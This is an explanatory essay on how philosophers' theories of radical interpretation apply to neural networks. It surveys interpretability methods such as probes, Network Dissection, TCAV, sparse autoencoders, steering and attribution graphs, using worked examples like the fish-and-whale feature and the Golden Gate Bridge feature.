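On a crude version of charity, Karl simply agrees with us. Lewis thought it more charitable to allow for Karl's circumstances, which may have misled him, and to ascribe to him the errors that we would have made. He suggested that there should be some common method M of learning from evidence such that, approximately,

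M(our evidence) = our beliefs

M(Karl's evidence) = Karl's beliefs

Similarly, the same basic values should lead from our beliefs to our desires and from Karl's beliefs to his. These assumptions are approximate because upbringing can change both the method and the values. For example, Karl may or may not have learned to distrust hasty generalisations or to like raw eel.

Truthfulness, Manifestation and the Triangle don't apply to an image classifier, because it has no language. The two equations look more promising, because developers can inspect the data a network learned from, whereas nobody has a full record of Karl's life. But the equations apply only if Karl learns roughly as we do, and a classifier that mistakes a panda for a gibbon because of noise invisible to us probably doesn't learn that way.

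In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) admitted that he had stated the problem too individualistically, as if Karl were the only one of his kind. It is fairly clear who else belongs to a person's kind, but a network's kind could include copies trained from a different random start, every model trained on the same text, or perhaps us.

### Reasonable mistakes

In "Reference, Meaning, and Belief" (1973), Richard Grandy had already proposed a principle in the spirit of Lewis's refinement. Under his principle of humanity, an interpreter should take the relations among a person's beliefs, desires and surroundings to be as similar as possible to her own. In his example, Paul arrives at a party and says "The man with a martini is a philosopher." The man in front of him is drinking water from a martini glass and is not a philosopher. The only man with a martini is out of sight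 in the garden and happens to be a philosopher. An interpreter who just wants Paul to be right will take him to mean the man in the garden. An interpreter who follows Grandy's principle will conclude that Paul means the man in front of him and is mistaken, as anyone in Paul's position might be.

In *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, McGinn (1986) wanted to drop charity altogether. He argued that if correct interpretation guaranteed that people are mostly right, nobody could even raise the sceptical worry that we might be badly mistaken about the external world or other minds, and he found this absurd. Davidson welcomed the same consequence as an answer to scepticism, so the argument is unlikely to persuade anyone who agrees with him. McGinn also proposed that the interpreter first attribute perceptual experiences, by working out how things look to the other person, and only then attribute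 beliefs and meanings. This gives her something to hold fixed without assuming that the beliefs are true.

*Rationality and Charity* (1983) attacks strong versions of charity for a more practical reason. It argues that they are likely to get in the way of understanding people, because psychologists and economists sometimes have good reasons for interpreting their subjects as irrational. A psychologist who reinterpreted every apparent fallacy as sound reasoning from unusual premises could never discover that people commit fallacies.

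Siantonas (2023) concludes that an interpreter should try to represent people as believing *well*, which may or may not mean believing truly. Philosophers disagree about what believing well is. Robert Williams favours rationality in light of experience, while Timothy Williamson thinks the correct interpretation is the one on which the person knows the most. Siantonas illustrates the difference between knowledge and true belief with a screen that shows random weather. Someone who mistakes the screen for a window may correctly believe that it is raining, but he doesn't know it, because he could easily have been wrong.

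In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) retell an example of Williamson's that shows why an interpreter should count what a speaker would know, not just what the speaker would be right about. Alex, who thinks that faces reveal character, looks at Bea and says "She is F, G and H", where the letters stand for traits. Bea has none of them, but by coincidence a stranger in New Zealand has all three. An interpreter who counts truths should take "she" to refer to the stranger, because Alex is then right about all three traits and wrong only in thinking that she is in front of him. But he wouldn't know that the stranger has any of those traits. If "she" refers to Bea, he at least knows that she is in front of him, because he can see her. Counting knowledge gives the right answer here because knowledge usually requires a suitable causal connection to the thing known about, and Alex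 has no such connection to the stranger.

### Fish and whales

Suppose a network trained on photographs of sea life has a feature that is active for fish and whales, but not for crabs, jellyfish or seaweed. The feature might mean "fish", in which case the network is wrong about whales, or "finned sea animal", in which case it is right. The same question can arise about people. In *Moby-Dick*, Ishmael insists that a whale is a fish, although he knows that it has lungs and warm blood, and readers can reasonably wonder whether he is mistaken about whales or just uses "fish" broadly.

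If a feature is active for all 900 fish and 100 whales in the test set, an interpreter who only counts correct responses will read it as "finned sea animal", which makes 1,000 responses correct instead of 900. But "whatever activates this feature" would score just as well, and on that reading the feature could never be wrong. Davidson's requirement of coherence gives her another way to choose between readings. Suppose that a second feature means "mammal", that it is also active for whales, and that the network otherwise treats "fish" and "mammal" as exclusive. Then the "fish" reading makes the network contradict itself over every whale, which is a further reason to prefer "finned sea animal". If the network instead suppresses "mammal" whenever the first feature is active, the "fish" reading makes it wrong about whales but not self-contradictory.

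An interpreter who follows Grandy or Lewis asks what a person would have concluded from the same training. If the photographs came with correct labels for fish but included hardly any whales, a person might well have learned "fish" and then mistaken a whale for a fish. On the "fish" reading, the network would then have made an understandable error. If nothing in the training separated fish from whales, a person would have had no reason to form the narrower concept, so "finned sea animal" is the better reading.

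McGinn's method does not by itself decide between the two readings. The network detects the same outlines and fins on both, and it is doubtful that it has any experiences to attribute. The nearest substitute would be the information in its early layers, but that information does not determine what the later feature means.

On Williamson's principle, the choice between the two readings depends partly on how common whales are in the network's surroundings. If the network could easily have been looking at a whale and responded in the same way, then on the "fish" reading it may not know that it is looking at a fish, even when it is looking at a cod. The "finned sea animal" reading therefore credits it with more knowledge. If whales are so rare that this mistake could not easily happen, the "fish" reading also credits it with a lot of knowledge, and the comparison is much closer.

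More evidence would help, whichever principle one prefers. Researchers could test seahorses, whose fins are hard to see, and extinct marine reptiles, which had fins but were not fish. They could also look at how the network uses the feature. If the network writes captions, they could activate the feature on a picture of a buoy and see how the caption changes. Mentions of gills and scales would favour "fish", while mentions of only swimming and fins would favour the broader reading.

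Another test is to train the network further with whales labelled as non-fish. The feature might stop responding to whales, as we would expect if it had represented "fish" all along. Or it might stay the same while a later unit learns to make an exception for whales, which would suggest that the feature represented something broader. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because training makes whatever change reduces errors most readily, and that change may not depend on what the feature meant before.

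### Logging a network's thoughts

A label such as "fish" still does not show what the network takes to be true. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) points out that a list of active concepts containing "kill" and "humans" does not distinguish "kill humans" from "don't kill humans". Even the whole sentence would not be enough, because a system that believes a war has broken out is very different from one that has a war as its goal. Philosophers call beliefs and goals propositional attitudes because they combine an attitude, such as belief or desire, with a proposition, which is something that can be true or false.

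Chalmers therefore wants to solve Lewis's problem for artificial systems. The interpreter has to derive a network's propositional attitudes from computational facts about it (its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history) and relevant facts about its environment. Unlike Karl's interpreter, she can have almost all the computational facts in practice. Chalmers's long-term aim is "thought logging", an automatic record of a system's attitudes over time. For a chess program, a log might record the goal of winning, then a judgement, with a confidence of 0.8, that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move. A complete log could be infinite, since anything that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. The log would have to be limited to active or important attitudes.

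Current methods provide parts of this. Jiahai Feng and colleagues used one probe to find names, another to find countries and a third to match names to countries, which let them recover propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy." But their method works only for kinds of propositions chosen in advance. Sparse autoencoders can find unexpected concepts, but they don't show how the concepts combine. Neither method extends easily to goals.

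Chalmers allows "generalized" attitudes that need no mind, to avoid disputes about whether machines have minds. On this view, even a thermostat can represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and have the goal that it should be 70. He expects the content of such states to depend on both the information they carry and how the system uses them. For our feature, we would therefore look at which photographs activate it and what the network then does, but the two can support different interpretations.

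*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a conference abstract from 2026, raises Quine's problem against this project. If interpretation means finding the beliefs and desires that make best sense of a system, several incompatible sets may do so equally well. There would then be no unique list of thoughts to log, and the log would depend on the interpreter's prior choices. The abstract concludes that one must either give up this approach to interpretation or justify strict constraints of ideal rationality or behaviour that single out one set of beliefs and desires.

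Access to the computational facts does not by itself answer this objection. In the whale example, we could know every weight and still have two readings. Chalmers can appeal to more than an interpreter's sense of what is reasonable, because information and use are facts about the system. But he admits that neither information nor use is enough on its own, and that theories based on use often leave content indeterminate. Some indeterminacy would be harmless. On a chessboard, "I win" and "my opponent loses" amount to the same thing, so a log could contain either. The choice would matter if the program could win without beating anyone.

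Assuming strict rationality also creates a problem, because language models often give different answers to the same question depending on how someone words it. Chalmers compares this to what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls in-between believing, where a person neither quite believes something nor quite fails to. If we required ideal consistency, we would have to either deny that the model has beliefs on such questions or invent different meanings for its answers until they agreed. Interpreting the model this charitably would hide the irregularities that a safety researcher is looking for.

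### Four conditions for belief

Daniel Herrmann and Ben Levinstein require less than ideal rationality. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), they propose four conditions that an internal representation should meet to count as a belief. Suppose a probe assigns each sentence a number between 0 and 1, and we want to read that number as the model's confidence that the sentence is true.

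The first condition, accuracy, requires the numbers to be high for true sentences and low for false ones on subjects where we can expect the model to be well informed. Coherence requires the numbers to behave roughly like probabilities. If "Paris is in France" gets 0.9, its negation should get about 0.1, and "Paris is in France and Rome is in Italy" should not get more than 0.9. Uniformity requires the model to represent truth in the same way across subjects, so that a probe trained on geography also works on arithmetic. The last condition, use, requires the model to rely on the representation when it produces its output.

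Herrmann and Levinstein treat these conditions as matters of degree, but meeting only one is not enough. A direction that tracks whether most people would agree with a sentence could be coherent, since people who accept a sentence usually reject its negation. It could also be accurate on easy questions. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that other researchers had proposed for reading a model's beliefs and found that they often failed on simple negations. A probe that classifies "Paris is in France" as true but misclassifies "Paris is not in France" has probably learned something other than truth.

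The conditions require a moderate amount of charity. Accuracy and coherence serve much the same purposes as Davidson's principles of correspondence and coherence. The use condition adds something that Davidson's interpreter could not check, because she did not examine what happened inside a speaker's head. The conditions rule out many bad readings, but they would probably not distinguish "this is true" from "a well-informed writer would say this" in a model that learned mostly from well-informed writers. To tell them apart, researchers would need texts where the two differ, such as fiction or propaganda.

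### Why the simplest reading is not enough

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann's *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018) shows that choosing the simplest theory, which is how most sciences break a tie, is not enough to separate what an agent wants from the mistakes it makes. A chess player who walks into checkmate may want to win and be playing badly, or may want to lose and be playing well.

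They describe an agent's behaviour by a policy π, which assigns an action to every situation. They explain the policy by a reward function R, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner p, which turns rewards into actions and includes all the agent's biases and blunders. An explanation fits if

p(R) = π

Many pairs of planner and reward function fit any given policy π. One consists of a perfectly rational planner and a reward function that gives 1 for doing whatever π does in a situation and 0 for anything else. Another reverses both the planner and the reward function, so the agent always acts against what it wants. In a third, the agent has no preferences and the planner produces π regardless of the reward.

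All these strange explanations are nearly as simple as an explanation can be, if we measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies something. For any pair that fits π, running the planner on the reward function produces π, so no such pair can be much simpler than π. Each strange pair is just π plus a short fixed instruction, so none is much more complex than π either. A realistic account of what somebody wants and where he goes wrong has to contain information that the behaviour alone does not, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it will usually be more complex. An interpreter who prefers simplicity could therefore conclude that the agent never errs. To avoid this, she has to add assumptions about what counts as a mistake.

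The same puzzle arises for concepts if we replace the policy with the pattern of inputs that activate a feature, the reward function with the feature's meaning, and the planner with the feature's tendency to go wrong. The whale feature could mean "finned sea animal" and never be wrong, "fish" and be wrong about whales, or "anything except a finned sea animal" and always be wrong. Simplicity gives no good reason to prefer "fish", even if "fish" is correct.

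The theorem covers less than this comparison suggests. It concerns preferences inferred from an agent's behaviour, whereas researchers can also examine a network's internal processing and training. These do not define error on their own, but an interpreter can base a definition on them. She might, for example, count a response as an error if it differs from the responses that led training to preserve the feature. The phrase "much more complex" also disregards differences in complexity up to a fixed amount. That amount can matter for small systems, where simplicity might still favour one interpretation over another in some cases. The result is therefore a good reason not to rely on simplicity or on activations alone, but it does not show that a network's concepts are unknowable.

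### Meaning from outside the network

Cappelen and Dever think that interpretability researchers focus too much on the internals of networks. They compare this with studying the threads of a banknote to find out why it has value. Their main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary network that turns down Lucie's mortgage application because it classifies her as high risk. To explain why its output means "high risk", they adapt Kripke's account of names. Training takes the place of the naming ceremony. People have labelled past cases as high or low risk, and a scoring function rewards the network for matching those labels, which anchors the output to the property of being high risk.

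Training data contain mistakes, however. Suppose Pat, who marked the cases, wrongly marked three reliable borrowers, A, B and C, as high-risk. The output might then mean "high risk", which is what Pat intended to mark, or "high risk or one of A, B and C", which is what the marked cases have in common. Pat might also have invented some cases, so there would be no real borrowers to check those marks against. Because of choices like these, Cappelen and Dever think we need a principle for choosing between theories of what fixes meaning.

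Cappelen and Dever take Williamson's principle and change whose knowledge counts. They say we should choose the theory that maximises what we, the interpreters, come to know, since we attribute contents to artificial systems in order to learn something. This seems right for SmartCredit, where the bank wants to know about risk and has no interest in the accident that befell A, B and C. It makes meaning depend on the interpreter's purposes, and Cappelen and Dever accept that interests play a role at this level. The revised principle is also easier to apply to outputs than to hidden features, because nobody marked training cases for the whale feature unless "fish" was one of the network's categories. Cappelen and Dever leave internal states for later.

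In a later paper, *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) go further and argue that the facts that give an AI's outputs their meaning may differ in kind from those that give ours meaning, even if the meanings themselves are familiar. Human names refer through causal chains partly because of how we happen to use names, and we could have used them differently. An AI may have no intentions or perception, and perhaps no beliefs or desires for a charitable interpreter to make sense of. GPT-3, an older language model, learned largely from a public archive of web pages, and they suggest that how the archive extracted and stored text might help determine what the model's sentences mean.

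Without some limit, this would let anything mean anything. Cappelen and Dever imagine someone who claims that his pet rock is saying that it's snowing, because in rocks the position of quartz crystals determines meaning. They reply that a theory of what fixes meaning must explain how the proposed facts could do what meanings do. Similarly, in a society without money, a change in bartering could amount to a recession, but a general need for haircuts could not, because it has nothing to do with economic growth.

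This limit leaves a lot of freedom, and it can lead to different readings of networks that are the same inside. Suppose one company uses our network to count fish in a catch and another uses it to steer ships away from large animals. In the first case, we have good reason to read the feature as "fish" and to treat its response to whales as an error to be fixed. In the second, treating the whales as mistakes would make no sense given the network's purpose.

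## How do researchers attach a concept to an activation?

The whale example started with a feature and two candidate labels, but a researcher studying a new network has neither. She can choose a concept and search the activations for it, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) calls a top-down approach. This only finds concepts that somebody thought to look for. She can also work bottom-up, by searching the activations for patterns, which may turn up some that nobody expected, but she then has to name them.

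### Probes

A probe learns from inputs that people have labelled, for example as photographs with or without a lion. With two possible labels, a linear probe consists of a direction w and an offset b, and for an activation vector h it gives the probability of a lion as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w·h is the score of h along w. The photograph with the vector (2, 1, 3) scored 3.6 along the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8). If b is −2, the probe gives it a probability of 0.83 and gives the photograph that scored 0 a probability of 0.12. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. It does not change the network, which is why Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare probes to thermometers.

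Alain and Bengio attached probes to successive layers of ResNet-50, an image classifier, and trained each one to predict what a photograph showed. The probes' error fell almost steadily, from 99 per cent on the raw pixels to 31 per cent at the last layer they list. Since later layers can't add information, they must be making it easier to read with a weighted sum. As an illustration, Alain and Bengio show a photograph of a lion next to the raw contents of the image file, which hold all the information but not in a form that a person could quickly recognise as a lion.

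A good result from a probe may owe little to what the network learned. When Alain and Bengio put probes on an untrained network for handwritten digits, its random layers alone reduced the error from 8 to 2 per cent. A probe can also memorise its training examples. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes a control for this by John Hewitt and Percy Liang, who gave words random labels and trained a second probe on those. They define selectivity as

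selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

A probe's 97 per cent accuracy at identifying nouns and verbs is less impressive if the probe also reaches 90 per cent on random labels. The gap between the two scores is called selectivity. It tends to be larger for linear probes than for more complex ones, which is a good reason to prefer linear probes. But high selectivity does not show that the network needs the information. Belinkov describes another study in which he and his colleagues trained models on data where every example had the same value for some property, so the property was useless for the task. Probes could sometimes learn to predict it anyway.

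Researchers choose the concept a probe looks for before measuring anything. Alain and Bengio describe a probe as testing for information about some factor, and they leave the factor's name blank. The probe's result cannot show that a different word would describe that information better.

### Matching units with labelled images

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) looked for the label that best fitted each of a network's existing units, rather than building a new direction to fit a label. They combined several collections of images with labelled regions. The labels, each corresponding to an English word, included 584 kinds of object, 234 parts of objects, 47 textures and 11 colours.

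In the networks they studied, a unit outputs a separate number for each location in an image. The method keeps only the locations where the unit is in the top 0.5 per cent of its activations across the whole collection. Call the region that remains M and the region that people labelled "lamp" L. The match is then

overlap = area in both M and L / area in M or L or both

where both areas are totals over many images. If M covers 300 pixels, L covers 500 and they share 100, the overlap is 100/700, or about 14 per cent. A unit receives the label with the highest overlap, as long as it passes the 4 per cent threshold. (In the airplane study, a program marked the objects, but the rest of the idea is the same.)

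The 0.5 per cent cut-off caps the overlaps that Freiesleben found unimpressive. Suppose airplanes cover 0.1 per cent of all the pixels. M is then about five times as large as all the airplanes combined, so even a unit that was always most active on airplanes could reach an overlap of only about 20 per cent. A low overlap therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the unit matches the concept poorly.

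Bau and colleagues also asked people to judge the labels by looking at 15 images with the most active regions highlighted and deciding whether a label described most of them. For units that people could interpret in the highest layer tested, raters accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels and 91 per cent of labels written by people. In the lowest layer, they accepted 37 and 82 per cent, because the list had too few words for the simple colours and textures that those units respond to. The method labelled one unit in a middle layer "crosswalk", while a person labelled it "horizontal lines", which is very close to Räz's worry about the airplane and the shiny tube.

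The researchers also tested whether individual units match concepts better than random directions do. They randomly rotated a layer's activation space, so that each new axis was a mixture of all 256 units. The number of different concepts that matched an axis fell by 80 per cent, even though the network's outputs stay exactly the same if the next layer undoes the rotation. The units of this network therefore match human concepts far more often than random directions do. The experiment did not test well-chosen directions, which might match concepts even better.

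### Stripes and zebras

Network Dissection is limited to the concepts on its list. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduces testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which lets users define a concept with their own pictures, sometimes just 30 from a search engine.

To find a direction for "striped", they train a linear classifier to separate the activations of striped pictures from those of random pictures. The concept vector v is at right angles to the boundary between the two groups and points towards the striped ones. This much is a linear probe. The method then measures how moving along v would affect the network's output for a photograph x:

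S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

In this formula, f(x) is the activation vector, and h is the score for "zebra" that the rest of the network computes from it. The gradient, ∇h, lists how fast that score rises with each entry of f(x). If the gradient is (0.5, −1, 2) and v is (0.6, 0, 0.8), then S is 1.9, and a step of 0.01 along v raises the zebra score by about 0.019.

The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S is positive, so 90 out of 100 gives 0.9. *α-TCAV* (2026) explains that a value near 1 means the concept mostly pushes towards the category, a value near 0 means it mostly pushes away from it, and 0.5 is neutral. Because only the sign of S counts, and not its size, a concept that raises the zebra score by a tiny amount in every photograph gets a TCAV score of 1.

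Even a random set of pictures produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. Reassuringly, they found that stripes mattered for zebras, red for fire engines, and Siberian huskies for dogsleds.

Kim and colleagues also trained a vector on pictures of CEOs and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The three most similar pictures showed pinstripes, so the direction labelled "CEO" is evidently closely related to suits. The significance test would not catch this, because suits can also affect an output consistently. Choosing better comparison pictures helps, and the researchers sometimes trained a vector to separate stripes from dots and meshes instead of from random images. But the pictures still determine the direction and the user supplies the label, so the two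 may not match.

### Learning a dictionary of directions

The earliest bottom-up work was manual. Barez and colleagues recount how researchers in 2015 and 2016 inspected single units in language networks and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. Chris Olah and colleagues later generated images that activate a unit as strongly as possible. Räz points out that these images look natural only if researchers add constraints, which may introduce patterns of their own. Some units also respond to unrelated things, such as cats and cars, as expected if the network stores features in superposition. Researchers therefore look at directions instead of single units.

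A sparse autoencoder learns such directions from activations alone. Its encoder computes how active each feature i is for an activation vector x:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·x + bᵢ)

The numbers in eᵢ and bᵢ are learned, and ReLU turns negative results into zero. The decoder rebuilds x by adding up the feature directions d, each multiplied by its activation, and a learned constant vector c:

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

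Training makes the following loss as small as possible on average:

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁|d₁| + f₂|d₂| + …)

The vertical bars stand for the length of a vector. The first term is the error in the rebuilt vector. The second is a penalty that grows with the features' activity, so that the autoencoder uses few of them at a time. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a layer has two units, one active for blue shapes and the other for squares. A blue circle gives (1, 0), a red square gives (0, 1) and a blue square gives (1, 1). If λ is 0.1 and c is zero, a dictionary with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) can rebuild all three vectors exactly. For the blue square, both features are active at strength 1, so the loss is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2.

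Now add a third direction, (0.71, 0.71), and suppose that the encoder learns

f₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

f₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

f₃ = ReLU(1.41x₁ + 1.41x₂ − 1.41)

The three shapes then produce these feature activations:

| Shape | Activation vector | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue circle | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Red square | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Blue square | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.41 | 0.14 |

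The decoder still rebuilds the blue square exactly, because 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) is (1, 1), but the loss has dropped from 0.2 to 0.14. Smith saw this advantage in having a separate entry for each combination. The new entry also affects f₁, which is now active only for blue shapes other than squares, much like the feature for women's names other than "Lily".

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active for a given fragment of text. The reconstructed activations accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the originals, leaving up to about a third that researchers could not label using these features. In the largest autoencoder, roughly 65 per cent of the features were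 never active in a sample of 10 million fragments, which left about 12 million that were.

This training uses no human labels, but it still involves some human judgement. Templeton and colleagues had no agreed measure of a dictionary's quality. They relied on the loss partly because, with their choice of λ, low-loss dictionaries tended to contain features that people could interpret.

### From a number to a name

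Training gave feature 31164353 in the largest dictionary a direction but no name, so Templeton and colleagues collected the texts that activated it most strongly. Nearly all mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge. Texts about similar bridges, other monuments and related tourist attractions activated it more weakly. The feature was also active for pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text, and Anthropic reports that it responded to discussions of the bridge in Japanese, Chinese and Greek. It must therefore detect more than the English words "Golden Gate".

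Nobody can label 12 million features by hand, so researchers use language models. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure, in which an "explainer" model writes a label and an "evaluator" model tests it. In a version based on work by Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI, the explainer receives the five texts that activate the feature most, with a number after each fragment showing how active the feature was. It then completes a sentence that begins "the main thing this neuron does is find".

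To test the label, researchers can give a model only the label and some new text, and have it predict how active the feature will be. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated. Here is an invented example with activations from 0 to 10.

| Text mentions | Real activation | Predicted from "the Golden Gate Bridge" | Predicted from "bridges" |
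|---|---|---|---|
| The Golden Gate Bridge | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| The Brooklyn Bridge | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Alcatraz | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| A sandwich | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Correlation** | | **0.91** | **0.76** |

The narrower label scores higher only because the test included the Brooklyn Bridge. Without that row, both labels would make the same predictions. The narrower label scores 0.91 even though it misses every weak activation.

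Boggust and colleagues use several other tests. In some, a model writes new texts to fit the label, and the researchers check whether these activate the feature. A label that is too broad, such as "bridges", scores poorly because many of the texts written to fit it would hardly activate the Golden Gate feature. In others, a model uses the label to pick out the activating texts from a mixture that includes random ones. Labels that are too narrow, such as "the Golden Gate Bridge in fog", score poorly on these tests because they miss texts that activate the feature.

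Templeton and colleagues had a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well roughly 1,000 texts that activated the feature fitted its proposed label. The texts that activated it strongly all fitted very well. But the researchers had chosen this feature and three others for the demonstration because all four were easy to interpret, so the result is not evidence of how good a typical label is. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* raises the worry that most of the Golden Gate feature's activations have nothing to do with the bridge. Most activations are weak, so a label can describe the 20 texts with the strongest activations perfectly and still be wrong about most of the others.

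### A stricter language for labels

Labels in ordinary English can be long and vague. Boggust and colleagues quote one that begins "The presence of the sequence 54 indicating a year, time, or numeric reference", for a feature that just detects the number 54. They propose writing labels in a small formal language, which they call semantic regexes after the "regular expressions" that programmers use to search text. It has three basic elements:

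- `[:symbol color:]` matches exactly that string of characters.
- `[:lexeme color:]` matches forms of the word, such as "colors" and "coloring".
- `[:field color:]` matches words for things of that kind, such as "red" and "blue".

A pattern can put elements in sequence, include alternatives or optional elements, or apply only in a certain context. For example, `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]` matches "7 p.m.", and a colour pattern restricted to politics matches the "Green" in "Green Party" but not the "green" in "green apple".

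Boggust and colleagues tested semantic regexes on features from two small families of language models and found them about as accurate as labels in English. The regexes had a median length of 41 characters, compared with 55 and 139 for two methods that use English. When the explainer saw different samples of a feature's activating texts, it gave the same label 33.6 per cent of the time with semantic regexes, and 12.2 and 0 per cent of the time with the English methods. Semantic regexes are therefore much more consistent, but the label still usually depends on which examples the explainer sees.

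Short labels can also mislead. The label `[:field musician:]` for a feature that responds to names like Taylor Swift wrongly suggests that the feature would also respond to "guitarist". In one study, 24 AI experts tried to write phrases that would activate a feature and one that narrowly would not. They did at least as well with semantic regexes for nine of the 12 features. One exception was a feature that responds to days of the week in full sentences. Its semantic regex led many participants to write just "Monday", which barely activated the feature.

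A field such as "color" is still an English word for a human category. The formal language makes it clearer how the parts of a label fit together, but it doesn't give researchers new categories.

### Changing the activations

The methods for labelling features described so far look at what activates a feature. Researchers can also check what the feature does, by changing it and letting the network carry on. To set feature i to a strength s, they move the activation vector along the feature's direction:

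x′ = x + (s − fᵢ)dᵢ

Raising a feature in this way is one form of steering. Setting s to zero removes the feature's contribution, which is called ablation. In the earlier dictionary with only the directions for blue and square, a red square gives (0, 1), and setting "blue" to 5 turns this into (5, 1). We would expect the network to treat the red square as blue, but it might also do something strange, because no shape in the example produces a 5.

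Anthropic reports that the steered Claude described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge and also focused on the bridge in its other replies. This fits the label "Golden Gate Bridge" better than "bridges" or "tourist attractions", which should have produced more varied replies. But Grindrod points out that researchers usually have to push a feature beyond its normal range to get a noticeable effect, and that this often breaks the model. Steering therefore shows what a feature can do when amplified, which may differ from what it does at normal levels, such as when someone mentions San Francisco.

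Ablation avoids this problem because it starts from the feature's normal strength. If removing the feature changes a reply, the feature contributed to that reply. An unchanged reply is harder to interpret, because another feature may have produced the same effect. Boggust and colleagues use both interventions in one of their tests of a label. The subject model continues random text with the feature turned up and again with it removed, and a second model judges whether the label fits the continuations.

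### From Dallas to Austin

Changing one feature at a time does not show how features work together, so researchers use transcoders to study this. A transcoder takes the vector that enters one part of a network and learns to predict the vector that comes out, using only a few features at a time. A sparse autoencoder instead rebuilds the vector it receives. In Grindrod's example, one part of a network deals mainly with word forms. A transcoder for that part would probably learn features for word forms, but a sparse autoencoder would also have to record everything else in the vector.

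Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues build on this in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). A language model contains attention layers, which move information between the words of a text, and multilayer perceptrons, which process the vector for each word separately. Ameisen and colleagues train a "cross-layer transcoder" to stand in for the multilayer perceptrons, creating a replacement model whose features are easier to interpret. For a given prompt, they then draw an attribution graph. Its points include the active features, and its arrows show how much one point contributes to another. In a simplified example, a feature with an activation of 3 and a connection of strength 0.5 to the word "Austin" adds 1.5 to the score for "Austin".

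Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. As Grindrod describes the graph, features for capitals and states become active, then a feature for Texas, which makes "Austin" more likely as the next word. The model could have reached the same answer without this intermediate step if it had memorised a direct link from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin".

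The graph describes the replacement model, which only approximates the original, so Lindsey and colleagues treat it as a source of hypotheses and test them by changing features. They report that they can manipulate the Texas step as well as see it. If the feature stands for Texas, replacing it with the corresponding feature for California should change the answer to Sacramento. This test is stricter than looking at examples, because the label has to fit both what activates the feature and what follows from it. The label "Dallas area" would explain why the prompt activates the feature, but a feature with that meaning should not also be active when the prompt mentions El Paso. The test still can't distinguish "Texas" from "Texan things", since both would lead to Austin.

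An attribution graph also depends on its feature labels. Without them, the Dallas graph would show only that one numbered feature supports another, which supports the word "Austin". Boggust and colleagues note that Ameisen's team still needed skilled people to relabel features before the graphs described what each feature did.

### What researchers use in 2026

The top-down methods need human words before they can start. The bottom-up methods need them later, but they do need them.

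| Method | Where human words come in |
|---|---|
| Linear probe | People label the inputs before training the probe |
| Network Dissection | People compile a list of labelled image regions, and the method picks from it |
| TCAV | A user names a concept and chooses pictures of it |
| Sparse autoencoder or transcoder | A person or a language model names each feature after training |
| Steering and ablation | A person or a language model describes how the output changed |
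| Attribution graph | The graph uses the names of its features |

Researchers can have a language model label features instead of doing it themselves, but the model's vocabulary still comes from text that people wrote. A label can score poorly either because the model missed a better phrase or because no better phrase exists.

Most of these methods are still in use. The survey by Barez and colleagues places the peak of probing between 2016 and 2019, but still discusses probes at length, along with controls such as random labels. It gives far more space to sparse autoencoders and their variants, and also covers transcoders, circuits found with replacement models, steering, and automated agents that carry out interpretability research. It has no section on Network Dissection, which is now mainly of interest as a forerunner of automatic labelling. Researchers continue to develop TCAV, and according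 to *α-TCAV*, the best existing version averages over several concept vectors to make the scores more stable. Barez and colleagues also describe a newer approach that needs no dictionary of features, in which researchers train a language model to answer questions about activations in natural language.

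## Can a model put its own activations into words?

A short label is enough for a feature that represents the Golden Gate Bridge, but some things researchers want to learn about a model take a full sentence to express. A safety researcher may want to know whether the model treats a request as a test, or why it ignored the result of a calculation. Several teams have therefore trained language models to describe activations in sentences. The describing model is usually a retrained copy of the model under study, and it receives only the activations, not the text that produced them.

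### Answering questions about a vector

A language model turns each fragment of text into a vector before processing it. Researchers can replace one of these vectors with an activation from the middle of a network and ask the model what the activation means. Without special training, this works poorly. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) describes an attempt with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model. When asked for the topic of the document the activation came from, the model answered that the document was empty. When prompted to continue an abstract, it gave some information about the topic, but 100 of 500 answers collapsed into repetition.

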